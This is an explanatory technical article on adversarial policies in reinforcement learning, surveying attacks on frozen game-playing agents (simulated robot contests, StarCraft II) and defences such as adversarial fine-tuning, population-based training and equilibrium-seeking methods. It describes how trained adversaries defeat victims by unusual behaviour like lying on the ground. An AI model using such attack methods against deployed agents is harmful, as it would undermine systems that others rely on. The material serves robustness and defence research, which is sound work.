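# Adversarial training and density-based detection as defences against adversarial policies in reinforcement learning

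## What an adversarial policy is, and the two defences

Reinforcement learning trains software agents by trial and error. At each time step, the agent receives an observation, which is what it can measure of its surroundings, and picks an action. From time to time it also receives a reward, a number that scores how well it is doing. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In most current systems, the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights to increase the total reward.

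An adversarial policy is an opponent that an attacker trains to make one particular agent, the victim, fail, using only moves the game allows any player. Unlike a normal opponent, it doesn't have to learn to play the game well. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019; presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2020) introduced the idea with simulated robots. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) used the same kind of attack against a Go program, and *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends it to settings with more than two parties.

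### Turning a two-player game into a one-player problem

The formal setting is a two-player Markov game, which has a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a transition function T and a reward function for each player. Given the current state and both players' actions, T gives the probability of each possible next state. Each player tries to maximise the sum of its own rewards, with later rewards counting for slightly less. The game is zero-sum if one player always loses what the other gains.

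Gleave and colleagues let the attacker control one of the two players. The attacker can play against the victim as often as it likes and watch what the victim does, but it can't look inside the victim's network. The victim's policy stays fixed throughout, which helps the attacker a good deal. Interviewed by Filan (2020), Gleave expressed some sympathy for the victim, because anyone who lost their memory after every game of chess would eventually meet an opponent who had found their worst blunder. But a fixed policy is also realistic, because developers of safety-critical systems commonly validate a model and then freeze it so that retraining can't introduce new faults.

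Freezing the victim is what makes the attack easy to set up. One step of the adversary's training goes like this:

1. The game is in state s, and the adversary picks an action a.
2. The software feeds the victim's observation into the frozen network and draws the victim's action b.
3. The simulator applies a and b together and produces the next state.
4. The adversary receives its own observation and reward, and the next step begins.

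To the adversary, the victim is part of the environment. The adversary faces a new transition function, T′(s, a) = T(s, a, b), with b drawn from the victim's policy, and is the only player left making decisions. This makes the problem an ordinary single-agent Markov decision process, which any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm can work on. *Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, an independent reimplementation of the attack, does the conversion with a few lines of code wrapped around the game. The adversary still has to learn by trial and error. Even with perfect knowledge of the simulator's physics, it doesn't know T′, because T′ also depends on the victim's policy.

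### Acting on the world instead of editing the input

*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier kind of attack on reinforcement learning, which changes the pixels that an Atari-playing policy receives as input. With pixel brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.001 per pixel often cut the score by half or more, although a change that small disappears when the picture is stored as a normal 8-bit image. In one Pong example, the attack added a fake ball below the real one, and the policy missed the real ball.

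Such an attacker needs write access to the victim's sensors. As Gleave told Filan, somebody with that much control over a robot has easier ways to break it. Other drivers can affect what a self-driving car's camera records, but they can't add noise to arbitrary pixels or make a building vanish.

An adversarial policy has to act within the physics and rules of the game. In the robot games, its limbs can't pass through each other, its joints bend only so far, and a goalkeeper that leaves its area loses. The victim's observations are therefore natural, in the sense that they show positions the opponent really took up. A filter that rejects physically impossible inputs would not reject any of them.

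### The founding experiment

Gleave and colleagues didn't train their own victims. They took them from Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, who had built a set of contests between simulated robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator and released the trained policies. The attack covered four games:

- You Shall Not Pass, in which a humanoid runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it.
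- Kick and Defend, a penalty shootout between a kicker and a goalkeeper.
- Sumo Humans, in which two humanoids try to knock each other down or out of a ring.
- Sumo Ants, the same contest with four-legged bodies.

The victims had trained for 680 million to 1,360 million time steps. Each adversary started from random weights and trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3% as many, in about eight hours on four processor cores. It received a reward only at the end of a game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a tie.

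In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary drops to the ground and stays there in a contorted position, and the runner falls over without being touched. This blocker wins 86% of games, compared with 47% for the normal opponent. In *Adversarial Policies*, the slides for a talk on the work, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues also report win rates of 93% for the adversary and 80% for the normal opponent in Kick and Defend, where the adversarial goalkeeper wriggles on the floor and makes no attempt to block the ball.

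The sumo results are much weaker. A humanoid wrestler that falls loses at once, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but against the other two the adversary won only 62% and 45%, less than the best normal opponents managed. The attack performed poorly in Sumo Ants. Gleave and colleagues suspect that how many values the adversary controls matters, since an ant's joint positions give it 15 and a humanoid's give it 24. Ants are also harder to topple, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

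*Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning* found a similar pattern with somewhat different success rates: 71% in You Shall Not Pass, 81% in Kick and Defend, 12% to 70% in Sumo Humans depending on the victim, and no success in Sumo Ants. So the attack works in more than one codebase, but not in every environment.

The adversary has found a particular kind of unfamiliar behaviour that the victim handles badly. Gleave and colleagues tested whether any strange behaviour, not just lying on the floor, would defeat the victims. They used two other opponents, one that moves at random and one that exerts no force. Both won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and in sumo, so unfamiliarity alone can't explain an 86% loss rate. The evidence is weaker for Kick and Defend, where the random and motionless goalkeepers won 30% to 50% of games.

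The victims were not fragile in general. Bansal and colleagues had tested one of their sumo agents in simulated wind, which was absent from its training. In the weakest wind tested, it stayed upright for 372 steps on average, compared with 179 for an agent trained only to walk.

### Blindfolding the victim

If the adversary wins by influencing what the victim observes, hiding the adversary from the victim should stop it from winning. Gleave and colleagues tested this with a runner as the victim. They left its weights unchanged and replaced the part of its observation that describes the opponent's position with a constant taken from a typical starting pose. The masked runner won 99% of games against the adversary, compared with about 14% for the unmasked runner.

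Against the normal opponent, which physically blocks the runner, the masked runner lost 78% of games, compared with 47% for the unmasked one. Masking is therefore more a diagnostic test than a defence. It shows that the adversary in You Shall Not Pass wins by influencing what the victim observes rather than by physically blocking it.

It is less clear how far this carries over to the other games. The founding paper describes a similar trend in them, but *Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning* reproduced the result only in You Shall Not Pass (99.2% against the adversary, and a drop from 50.9% to 19.3% against the normal opponent). Its explanation is that some observations give the opponent's position relative to the victim's own body. If that value stays fixed, the victim perceives an opponent that moves with it, which could confuse it in a new way. According to the same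 paper, the original experiment updated the value as the victim moved.

The results also form a loop. The masked runner beats the adversary, the adversary beats the sighted runner, the sighted runner narrowly beats the normal blocker, and the normal blocker beats the masked runner. The four therefore can't be ranked from best to worst. Games with such loops are called non-transitive.

### Best response, equilibrium and exploitability

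Rock-paper-scissors, the standard non-transitive game, is small enough to show exactly what it means for a policy to be open to attack. Suppose the victim plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The adversary scores 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

| Adversary's move | Victim plays rock (50%) | Victim plays paper (25%) | Victim plays scissors (25%) | Adversary's average |
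|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 | +0.25 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 | −0.25 |

The best response to a fixed opponent is the policy that scores highest against it. Here, that means playing paper every time, which scores 0.25 on average. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies in which neither player gains by changing its policy alone. In this game's equilibrium, both players pick each move a third of the time, and every average in the last column becomes zero.

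The exploitability of a policy π is how much worse it does against its best response than an equilibrium policy would do. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, write it as v* − v(π, b(π)), where v* is the score that equilibrium play guarantees, b(π) is the best response to π, and v(π, b(π)) is π's score against that response. The victim in the table scores −0.25 where an equilibrium player would score 0, so its exploitability is 0.25. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) averages the gap over both players' policies, and that average is zero exactly when the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

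If a victim played its side of an equilibrium, no opponent could beat it on average, including an adversarial policy. It wouldn't exploit weak opponents very well, though. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who mixes all three moves evenly only ties on average with one who always plays rock.

Training an adversary is a search for the best response to the victim, but the search may not find it. If the attacker in the table had settled on rock, it would have averaged zero and the victim would have looked safe, even though paper would have beaten it on average. Because no adversary can outscore the best response, the damage a trained adversary does, measured against the value of the game, is a lower bound on the victim's exploitability.

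The bound can be far from the true value. Timbers and colleagues trained attackers against their own chess version of AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing itself. The attack worked against the version trained for 50,000 batches but failed from 100,000 onwards. Yet the finished agent couldn't beat the chess engine Stockfish above level 5, so its play was still imperfect. The researchers think the attacker never won a game by chance, so it had nothing to learn from.

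Exact calculation isn't feasible in games of this size because it requires searching the whole tree of possible positions. Recent work still usually freezes the policy and trains a new opponent against it instead, as *GARIP* (2026) does. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) does the same for a poker-like bluffing game and labels its result a lower bound.

### Why self-play doesn't close the gap

The result is rather surprising because the victims had spent their whole training facing opponents that were trying to beat them. They were trained by self-play, in which an agent plays against current or past copies of itself or of its training partner. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, describe self-play as a loop that takes the current agent, finds one that beats it, and repeats. If the game is transitive, each new agent also beats all the earlier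 ones. Rock-paper-scissors is not transitive, so the loop goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock without any improvement.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, states that some idealised versions of self-play provably reach a Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games of perfect information. It warns that in other games self-play can cycle and leave policies that are easy to exploit. The guarantee does not cover the robot games, because neither robot observes the complete state.

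In practice, Gleave explained to Filan, ordinary self-play updates both players after short stretches of training, so neither gets near a best response to the other. The two players can also share a blind spot that neither has any incentive to fix. When he and his colleagues continued training the normal opponent against the frozen victim, it didn't improve because it was stuck in a local equilibrium, where small changes to the policy don't help even though a very different policy would win easily. Bansal and colleagues had already noticed that long training made agents overfit to their opponent. They drew opponents at random from older versions, which made the policies more robust, but evidently not enough to withstand adversarial policies.

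The reward in You Shall Not Pass probably contributed too. Bansal and colleagues gave the blocker 1,000 points if it stopped the runner and was still standing at the end, 0 if it stopped the runner but wasn't standing, and −1,000 if the runner got through. A blocker that wins 86% of games lying down therefore averages −140 points, while one that wins 47% standing up averages −60. Normal training gave blockers little incentive to try lying down, so the runner had little chance to learn to face opponents on the ground. The weakness was still real for the runner, which lost 1,000 points whether or not the blocker that stopped it was standing.

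### Two ways to defend

Adversarial training continues the victim's training on games or positions produced by adversaries. In the simplest version, the adversary is now frozen and the victim learns to beat it. The victim usually also plays some games against normal opponents so that it doesn't forget how to play them. Gleave (2020), in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, reports that the retrained runner coped with the adversary it had trained against, but repeating the attack produced a new adversary that beat it.

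Density-based detection leaves the victim's policy unchanged and tries to detect unusual inputs or activations (the values computed inside the network as it processes an observation). The defender records the victim's observations or activations during normal play and fits a density model, which gives each new data point a likelihood. The detector raises an alarm when the likelihood drops too low. Gleave and colleagues found that their adversaries caused very unlikely activations in the victim, but they used the density model to understand the attack and never ran it as an alarm. Their slides list detection alongside adversarial training as future work. Gleave told Filan that the best one might hope for is a policy that can flag a situation as too strange to handle, and that even this seemed quite hard.

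Adversarial training needs examples of attacks, and it may teach the victim little beyond how to handle those examples. A density model is trained only on normal play, so it doesn't require known attacks, but it can detect only attacks to which it assigns low probability. Either defence could work perfectly against the adversary that lies on the floor and still fail against the next one, so both should be judged by whether they protect against attacks that haven't been found yet.

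## Fine-tuning the victim against a known adversary

The simplest kind of adversarial training runs the attack in reverse, with the adversary frozen and the victim learning. This is a form of fine-tuning, which means resuming training from the weights a network already has instead of starting again from random ones. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train an adversary against the original victim, then freeze the adversary.
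2. Have the victim play the frozen adversary, with a positive reward for a win and a negative one for a loss or a tie.
3. After each batch of games, adjust the victim's weights to make the actions that led to higher rewards more likely.
4. After a set number of time steps, stop training and release the new victim with its weights frozen.

With the adversary frozen, the victim faces a single-agent problem, as the adversary did earlier. Gleave and colleagues therefore reused the learning algorithm from their attack, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which keeps each update to the policy small. They searched again for good training settings but got similar results, so they kept the settings from the attack, including the number of time steps. Fine-tuning the victim therefore takes about as much computation as the attack.

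### Single and dual training

In single training, the victim plays only the adversary. In dual training, the software picks an opponent at random at the start of each game, either the adversary or a normal opponent. Both versions maximise the same expression:

p · R(v, normal opponent) + (1 − p) · R(v, adversary)

Here R(v, x) is the average total reward that victim v earns against opponent x, and p is the share of games against the normal opponent. In single training, p is zero.

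When p is zero, the victim gets no reward for playing well against a normal opponent. It uses the same weights against every opponent, so an update that helps against an adversary that lies on the floor can overwrite what the victim had learned about blockers that stand up, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

In You Shall Not Pass, both versions cut the known adversary's win rate from 87% to around 10%. However, the singly trained runner lost its ability to play against the normal opponent. The dually trained runner did better, although it lost to the normal opponent in 57% of games, up from 48% before fine-tuning. (Elsewhere, the founding paper gives the 87% as 86% and the 48% as 47%.) Each win rate comes from 1,000 games, so chance is unlikely to explain the nine-point gap, but the result is for one retrained runner in one environment.

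Dual training leaves the runner worse against the normal opponent, even though it practises against both. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the original runner may have relied on features of its observations that help against a normal opponent but are easy to manipulate. If so, the runner can't become robust without giving up something useful. Masking the runner involved a similar but larger trade-off. A more mundane explanation is that dual training spends only part of a short training run on the normal opponent, which a longer run could have tested.

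### Attacking the new victim

Gleave and colleagues then repeated the attack on each fine-tuned runner, freezing it and training a new adversary against it from scratch. Both new adversaries won at least as often as the first adversary had against the original runner.

Like the first adversary, the new adversaries lie on the ground, but they win by tripping the runner, whereas the first won without contact.

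An attacker who can train against the released victim wins as often as before, so the lower bound on the victim's exploitability hasn't fallen. The defence also requires another round of training and, with dual training, worsens the victim's results in normal play.

More hopefully, fine-tuning may have removed one class of attack. A runner that collapses because another agent is lying nearby would be unsafe even without an adversary, and the fine-tuned runners seem to have lost that fault. Tripping a runner is also much closer to what a blocker is supposed to do. Gleave and colleagues interpreted their result this way and thought the defence worth scaling up. They proposed adding new agents to a pool of opponents during training, and training for long stretches against each fixed opponent.

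The new adversaries also beat the original runner, so fine-tuning probably didn't create the weakness to tripping. This slightly supports the hopeful reading. The runner had at least two weaknesses from the start, and the first attack happened to find the one that needed no contact. If there are few such weaknesses, a defender could keep finding and fixing them until none are left, but two rounds of attack are too few to establish how many there are.

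Fine-tuning therefore repaired the one known fault but did not protect the new victim from an attacker who could train against it.

### Stronger adversaries as training partners

If the victim learns only to beat the opponents it trains against, it might learn more from a stronger adversary. Later researchers built stronger attacks and retrained victims against some of them.

*Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gave the adversary an extra objective. The method trains one network to imitate the victim's policy and another to predict the victim's next observation. The extra objective then favours actions that would change the victim's next action a lot but its observation only a little. This objective counts for more when the victim's action depends heavily on the adversary. The method estimates that dependence from gradients, which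 measure how much each input affects the output.

The new attack won about 60% of games on average in You Shall Not Pass, compared with about 50% for the original method. In a simulated game of Pong, the new attack won 100% and the original won 90%. The 50% is lower than the founding paper's 86%, probably because the 86% came from the best of five training runs, while Wu and colleagues averaged over eight.

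They then collected games between the victim and the new adversary and retrained the victim on them. The victim learned to beat that adversary but lost its ability to beat ordinary agents, the same forgetting that single training caused in the founding experiment. They didn't test the retrained victim against a newly trained adversary, or retrain a second victim against a weaker adversary for comparison. The experiment therefore can't show whether retraining against the stronger adversary works better.

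Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021) did make that comparison in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*. In games that aren't strictly zero-sum, an adversary that only maximises its own reward may never learn to hurt the victim. In the strategy game StarCraft II, for example, a player can earn intermediate rewards that barely affect its opponent. Their attack therefore maximises the adversary's expected reward minus the victim's, and it won 98% of StarCraft II games, compared with 31% for the original method.

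The researchers retrained one set of victims against adversaries from their own method and another set against adversaries from the original method. They mixed in normal games to prevent forgetting. The table gives the share of games that each victim won or drew against the stronger adversary.

| Game | Original victim | Victim retrained on the weaker adversary | Victim retrained on the stronger adversary |
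|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 14% | 35% | 68% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 26% | 86% | 93% |
| Sumo Humans | 53% | 71% | 90% |
| Sumo Ants | 86% | 91% | 98% |
| StarCraft II | 2% | 4% | 89% |

Training on the stronger adversary gave better protection against it in every game. It also protected the victims against the weaker adversary, which they hadn't trained against. They scored 66% to 99% against it, roughly the same as or better than the victims that had trained on it. Guo and colleagues conclude that developers should retrain against the most powerful adversary they can build.

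The middle column of the table is more informative about attacks nobody has found yet, because it shows how retraining on one attack carries over to a different one. It carried over well in You Shall Not Pass, where the two adversaries behave in similarly odd ways, so the retrained runner had already practised against something like the stronger attack. In StarCraft II, retraining on the weaker adversary raised the victim's score against the stronger one only from 2% to 4%, although the victim won or drew 87% of its games against the weaker one.

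Sumo Ants is a poor test of fine-tuning. The stronger adversary in this game mostly jumps out of the ring, because a fall without contact counts as a draw. The victim usually draws whether or not it has been retrained, so a measure that combines wins and draws barely reflects the attack.

Retraining did not greatly reduce the victims' win rates against regular agents. In the four robot games, these rates changed by at most seven percentage points, and the runner in You Shall Not Pass went from 60% to 59%. In StarCraft II, the retrained victim won 83% of games against a regular agent, up from 46%. These tests used only 100 games each, so small differences mean little. Even so, the runner's result gives some reason to doubt the founding experiment's suggestion that making a victim more robust must worsen its normal play.

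However, Guo and colleagues trained both kinds of adversary against the original victims and didn't train a new one against a retrained victim. The fine-tuned runner in the founding experiment would have looked just as secure before it faced a new adversary, since the known adversary's win rate had fallen to around 10%. The evidence for stronger training partners is therefore limited to existing attacks, and it comes from only one pair of attack methods.

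### Adversaries that can see inside the victim

A defender can build a stronger adversary by giving it access to the victim's network, which most attackers don't have. In *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022) trained such white-box adversaries in a simulated football game. At every time step, the adversary received its normal observation plus some of the victim's internal values. These could be the probabilities the victim gave to each action, its estimate of how well the game was going, or the activations in the last layer of its network.

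The best white-box adversaries did as well against 20 victims after 5 million time steps as ordinary adversaries did after 50 million. This tenfold reduction in training would be valuable to a developer who has to find weaknesses before release.

In the experiment on training partners, the victim was instead a simulated robot called HalfCheetah, with no opponent in its environment. Each adversary disturbed the robot's own actions, which a rival player could not do. Training alternated between the robot and a group of three adversaries. The researchers then removed the adversaries and tested the robot under 64 combinations of altered friction and mass, but did not test it against new attacks.

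Two versions of *White-Box Adversarial Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Casper, Hadfield-Menell and Kreiman, reach different conclusions. The workshop version reports that white-box training made agents more robust to the altered physics. HalfCheetah scored 1,019 on average after white-box training, 914 after training with ordinary adversaries and 902 after training with no adversary. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the scores were 716, 645 and 673 respectively. Of the four statistical comparisons, only the one between the two kinds of adversary in Hopper was significant at the 5% level.

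The later version found that training against white-box adversaries was not clearly better than training against ordinary ones in HalfCheetah, though it still beat training with no adversary. This version used PPO instead of the workshop version's learning algorithm, and kept the best 25 of 50 agents of each type instead of the best 20 of 40. At least in this one simple environment, an adversary can be much better at finding weaknesses without being a noticeably better training partner. Whether white-box adversaries would help in a two-player game is an open question.

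### Why repeating the fix may not help

Even if one round of fine-tuning removes one kind of attack, repeatedly training a new adversary and fine-tuning the victim against it can go wrong, as rock-paper-scissors shows. Suppose the victim starts by always playing rock, each new adversary is a best response to the current victim, and single training continues until the victim plays the best response to that adversary. As before, a win scores 1 and a loss −1.

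| Round | Victim before | New adversary | Victim after fine-tuning | Its score against that adversary | Its exploitability | Exploitability of the average victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Paper | Scissors | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Scissors | Rock | Paper | +1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | Paper | Scissors | Rock | +1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | Rock | Paper | Scissors | +1 | 1 | 0.25 |

Each fix works perfectly against the adversary that prompted it, so a developer who tested each victim only against the latest adversary would record four successes in four rounds. But exploitability stays at 1, the worst possible value, because a victim that always plays the same move always loses to another one. After three rounds the victim is playing rock again, and the fourth round repeats the first.

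The last column shows what happens if the developer keeps every fine-tuned victim and draws one at random before each game. After two rounds, the average victim plays scissors half the time and paper half the time. The best response is scissors, which ties half the games and wins the rest, for a score of 0.5. After three rounds, the average victim plays each move a third of the time, which is the equilibrium. The fourth round adds a second scissors player, so an adversary that plays rock scores 0.25. In general, the average victim's exploitability after round n is zero when n is a multiple of three and 1/n otherwise, so it shrinks towards zero even though each individual victim remains as exploitable as the first.

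Averaging here means mixing the victims' behaviour. Averaging their network weights would generally give a different policy, and often a bad one. The mixture protects the victim only if the opponent can't tell which member it is facing. In rock-paper-scissors both players move at once, so the opponent sees no behaviour before it has to choose. But a game of You Shall Not Pass lasts a couple of hundred time steps, so an adversary could in principle recognise the runner from its first few strides and choose the matching attack.

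Rock-paper-scissors is an extreme case because no move is better than another overall. In a game that also involves skill, a round of fine-tuning might permanently fix a real mistake, and a neural network can remember how to beat several earlier adversaries at once. The example therefore shows that beating the latest adversary is no evidence of progress, but it doesn't prove that repeated fine-tuning must cycle. Training against a population of past adversaries is meant to give a single victim the benefit of averaging. A later experiment in Go ran the basic loop for nine rounds.

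### Alternating training in growing bursts

Volodin tested repeated fine-tuning in You Shall Not Pass during an internship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, with code published as HumanCompatibleAI's *better-adversarial-defenses*. The adversary trains against a frozen victim, then the victim trains against the frozen adversary. They keep alternating, and the number of training steps per turn grows exponentially.

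Longer bursts give the player in training more time to approach a best response than the short turns of ordinary self-play do. With the exponential schedule, the developer also does not have to guess the right burst length in advance, because one run covers a wide range of lengths.

Volodin compared several versions. In the simplest, one victim and one adversary took turns. Another added the frozen normal opponent, which the victim met in half its games. The largest version had five adversaries, each starting from random weights, and the victim maximised:

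½ · R(v, normal opponent) + ½ · (average of R(v, adversary) over the five adversaries)

It also included an entropy bonus, a small reward for unpredictable actions that encourages a policy to explore.

With one adversary and no normal opponent, whichever player was training tended to improve at the other's expense, as in the rock-paper-scissors loop. When the normal opponent was added, the rewards stabilised after some early swings. Stable rewards only mean that neither player was still finding improvements. Self-play had already brought the original runner to that point, and an adversary trained from scratch still beat it. Longer bursts didn't make the victims more robust either, so the results did not support the central idea of the design.

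The version with five adversaries did worst. Its victim generally lost, and adversaries from both this version and the smaller one beat it easily. The adversaries from this version were also weak and failed against the victims from the smaller one. Volodin attributes this to the victim having to handle six different opponents with a network no larger than any one of theirs. If that is right, a varied set of opponents may help only when the victim has enough capacity and training time to learn from all of them.

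The project produced a wider range of attacks. Some adversaries did the splits, some sat and jumped, some dropped onto their backs or sides, and some knocked the runner down with a hand. When Volodin played the victims and adversaries from the experiments against one another, the results contained loops, as in rock-paper-scissors, though some of the win rates in these loops were close to 50%.

Volodin also counted how often the players touched, which bears on the hopeful reading of the founding experiment. One group of adversaries won by tripping the runner, and contact mattered more to the result the more of it they made, while another group won without contact. So repeated training didn't eliminate attacks that work without touching the runner. Since the count covered all pairings, including adversaries against victims they hadn't trained with, it doesn't show whether the final victims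 had become harder to beat without contact.

The project defines a good defence as one in which the victim plays about as well as before against the normal opponent, beats every adversary found so far, and holds up against a new adversary trained for a reasonable time. The evaluation mostly tests the first two conditions, because it uses players from the alternating training. It doesn't include training an adversary from scratch against a finished victim, the method Gleave and colleagues used to break their own defence.

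HumanCompatibleAI reports that it couldn't reproduce the earlier results with RLlib, a widely used training library, even after a separate search for good settings. The project ended up using RLlib to run the games and a second library, Stable Baselines, to update the policies. This matters when testing a defence, since an adversary can lose to a hardened victim just because the attacker's training code is worse.

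## Training against many adversaries and aiming for an equilibrium

The fine-tuned runner in the original experiment had trained against one adversary and at most one normal opponent. Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, conjectured that it lost to new adversaries because it had trained against too few kinds of opponent. Fine-tuning against a single adversary may only move the victim from one local equilibrium to another, where it withstands that adversary but not new ones.

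If they are right, training against many adversaries at once should also protect the victim from some that it did not face in training. Two later methods instead draw on game theory and aim for an equilibrium, where no adversary could do better against the victim than its training partner does.

### One protagonist, many opponents

Population-based training produces one agent for release, the protagonist, with the help of n opponents:

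1. Give every opponent the same network design, learning algorithm and objective, but a different random seed, so that each starts from different weights.
2. Freeze the protagonist and train each opponent against it.
3. Freeze the opponents and train the protagonist against all of them.
4. Alternate between these two stages until every agent has trained for the same number of time steps, then release the protagonist.

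The method trains n + 1 agents for equally long, so it takes n + 1 times as much compute as training the protagonist alone. Splitting one agent's training time among all the opponents would take less compute, but Czempin and Gleave avoided this because they suspected that it weakens large populations. Vinitsky and colleagues had earlier trained robot controllers against populations of adversaries that disturbed the physics, and had seen little benefit from increasing the population beyond a fairly small size.

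Czempin and Gleave argue that training against many opponents should help against a new adversary because the new adversary learns in much the same way as those opponents did, so it will probably end up close to one of them. They also expect that, with enough variety, the protagonist will find it easier to learn one generally sound policy than n separate tricks. However, Volodin's victims that faced five adversaries did worse than those that faced one, which gives some reason for doubt.

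### Laser Tag and Simple Push

Czempin and Gleave tested the method in two games much simpler than the robot contests. They trained five victims for each setting, usually for 25 million time steps, and attacked each finished victim with three newly trained adversaries. The adversaries could train for up to 50 million steps, twice the usual number for a victim.

In Laser Tag, two players move around a grid with obstacles. A player gains a point for hitting the other with a light beam and loses one when hit. The game is symmetric, so an adversary with an average score above zero is beating its victim. Adversaries needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to start beating victims trained by self-play, but the results varied a lot, and some of these victims were hard to attack.

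The researchers then trained protagonists against populations of 20, 40, 60 and 80 opponents. Adversaries generally needed more training steps to beat protagonists that had faced larger populations, although the trend was noisy and each increase in population brought a smaller gain. They needed almost twice as many steps to beat protagonists trained against 80 opponents as to beat those trained through self-play.

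Training 80 opponents for 25 million steps each takes the defender 2 billion extra steps, while the attacker needed fewer than 15 million extra. The advantage also disappeared when the attackers kept training. On average, they eventually beat the population-trained victims, whereas their average score against the self-play victims fell after about 20 million steps. Czempin and Gleave suspect that training an adversary against a self-play victim is unstable. A real attacker could avoid the drop by saving copies of the adversary during training and using the best one, so the falling average should not reassure a defender much.

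Population-based training therefore delayed the attack in Laser Tag without preventing it. A delay can still be useful if the developer limits how many games an outsider may play against the victim. Czempin and Gleave think the method could stop many poorly resourced attackers, but probably not a nation-state.

Simple Push has two landmarks, one of which is the real target. One player, the defender, knows which it is. The other, the aggressor, scores more when it is near the target and the defender is far away. The attack failed in the original game, so the researchers added a channel through which each player could send the other one of 50 tokens. The tokens affected neither movement nor score, and a perfect player would ignore them. Adversaries succeeded when there were 50 or more tokens to choose from and failed when there were fewer than 25. This fits the suspicion raised by the failed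 attacks in Sumo Ants that an adversary does better when it controls more of what the victim observes.

The aggressor was easier to exploit than the defender. An adversary playing the defender earned almost twice the normal return, probably because the aggressor has to watch the defender to find the target, which makes it easy to mislead. Czempin and Gleave trained aggressors against 2, 4, 8 and 16 opponents. Even the aggressor trained against only two did about as well against a new adversary as the self-play aggressor did against its own training partner. Adversaries had to train at least as long as the victim to beat it, and those that trained twice as long were only slightly ahead.

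Going from 2 opponents to 16 made no clear difference. One explanation is that Simple Push has only a few broad strategies, which two opponents may already cover. Another is that the victim can easily learn to ignore the token channel. Two opponents that start from different weights may well send different meaningless tokens, and ignoring the tokens is the simplest way to cope with both. If that happened, the victim only learned to ignore an input that never mattered. The runner in You Shall Not Pass can't ignore its opponent in the same way, because it needs to see the blocker when it plays a normal opponent.

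### Do different seeds give real diversity?

The opponents share an objective and a learning algorithm, and nothing in the method encourages them to differ, so 80 seeds might produce 80 distinct strategies or only variations on a few. Czempin and Gleave did not measure how differently their opponents behaved. The gain from 20 to 80 opponents in Laser Tag suggests that the extra seeds added something new, but the gains shrank as opponents were added, as one would expect if later opponents mostly repeated earlier ones.

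The method is expected to work because a new adversary that learned in the same way as the old ones should resemble them, so an attacker can look for a different kind of adversary by changing the algorithm or the reward. All the attacks in this experiment used the method from the founding paper, and Czempin and Gleave accept that other attacks might succeed. In the earlier StarCraft II experiment, training against one attack method gave almost no protection against another. Testing a population-trained victim against a second attack method would show much more than adding another 20 seeds.

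Czempin and Gleave propose training the opponents to differ from one another as much as possible, which might give the same protection with fewer opponents. They expect the number needed to depend more on how many distinct strategies a game has than on how many states it has. Some tiny games have many strategies, while some large video games have only a few sensible ones. If they are wrong, the method will scale badly, because a more complex game would need more opponents and each would take longer to train.

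### Policy-space response oracles

Population-based training gives every opponent equal standing. Policy-space response oracles, a general scheme that Lanctot and colleagues published in 2017, instead works out which opponents matter and trains against a weighted mixture of them:

1. Start with a small pool of policies for each side.
2. Play every policy in one pool against every policy in the other, and record the average scores in a table.
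3. Treat the table as a small game and find its equilibrium, which gives each side a mixture of its existing policies.
4. Train a new policy for each side as an approximate best response to the other side's mixture, add it to the pool, and repeat.

Suppose both pools in rock-paper-scissors contain only rock. The best response is paper, so both sides add it. With these larger pools, both sides play only paper, since it beats rock and ties with itself. The best response is now scissors. Once the pools contain all three moves, the equilibrium mixes them equally and no new policy can score above zero, so the process can stop. Repeated fine-tuning goes through the same three moves but never stops, because it forgets the earlier ones.

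The scheme relies on reinforcement learning to find the best response to each mixture. If training misses that response, the pool stops growing too early and the mixture looks safer than it is. Training a new best response in every round also takes a lot of computation. Even so, Czempin and Gleave think the scheme might match their results with a smaller increase in computation.

### Why an equilibrium policy has a guaranteed worst case

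In *PATROL*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2023) start from the properties of an equilibrium. They had found that repeated retraining did not stabilise over ten rounds in any of four games, including You Shall Not Pass and StarCraft II.

Let V(v, a) be the average total reward of victim v against opponent a. The game is zero-sum, so the opponent receives −V(v, a). If v\* and a\* form a Nash equilibrium, two conditions hold:

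- For every victim policy v, V(v, a\*) ≤ V(v\*, a\*).
- For every opponent policy a, −V(v\*, a) ≤ −V(v\*, a\*).

Reversing the signs in the opponent's condition gives V(v\*, a) ≥ V(v\*, a\*), so v\* averages at least V(v\*, a\*) against any opponent. This holds even for attacks that nobody has found, because a can be any policy.

The victim's condition shows that no other policy has a better worst case. Any alternative v scores at most V(v\*, a\*) against a\*, so its worst score can't be higher than that.

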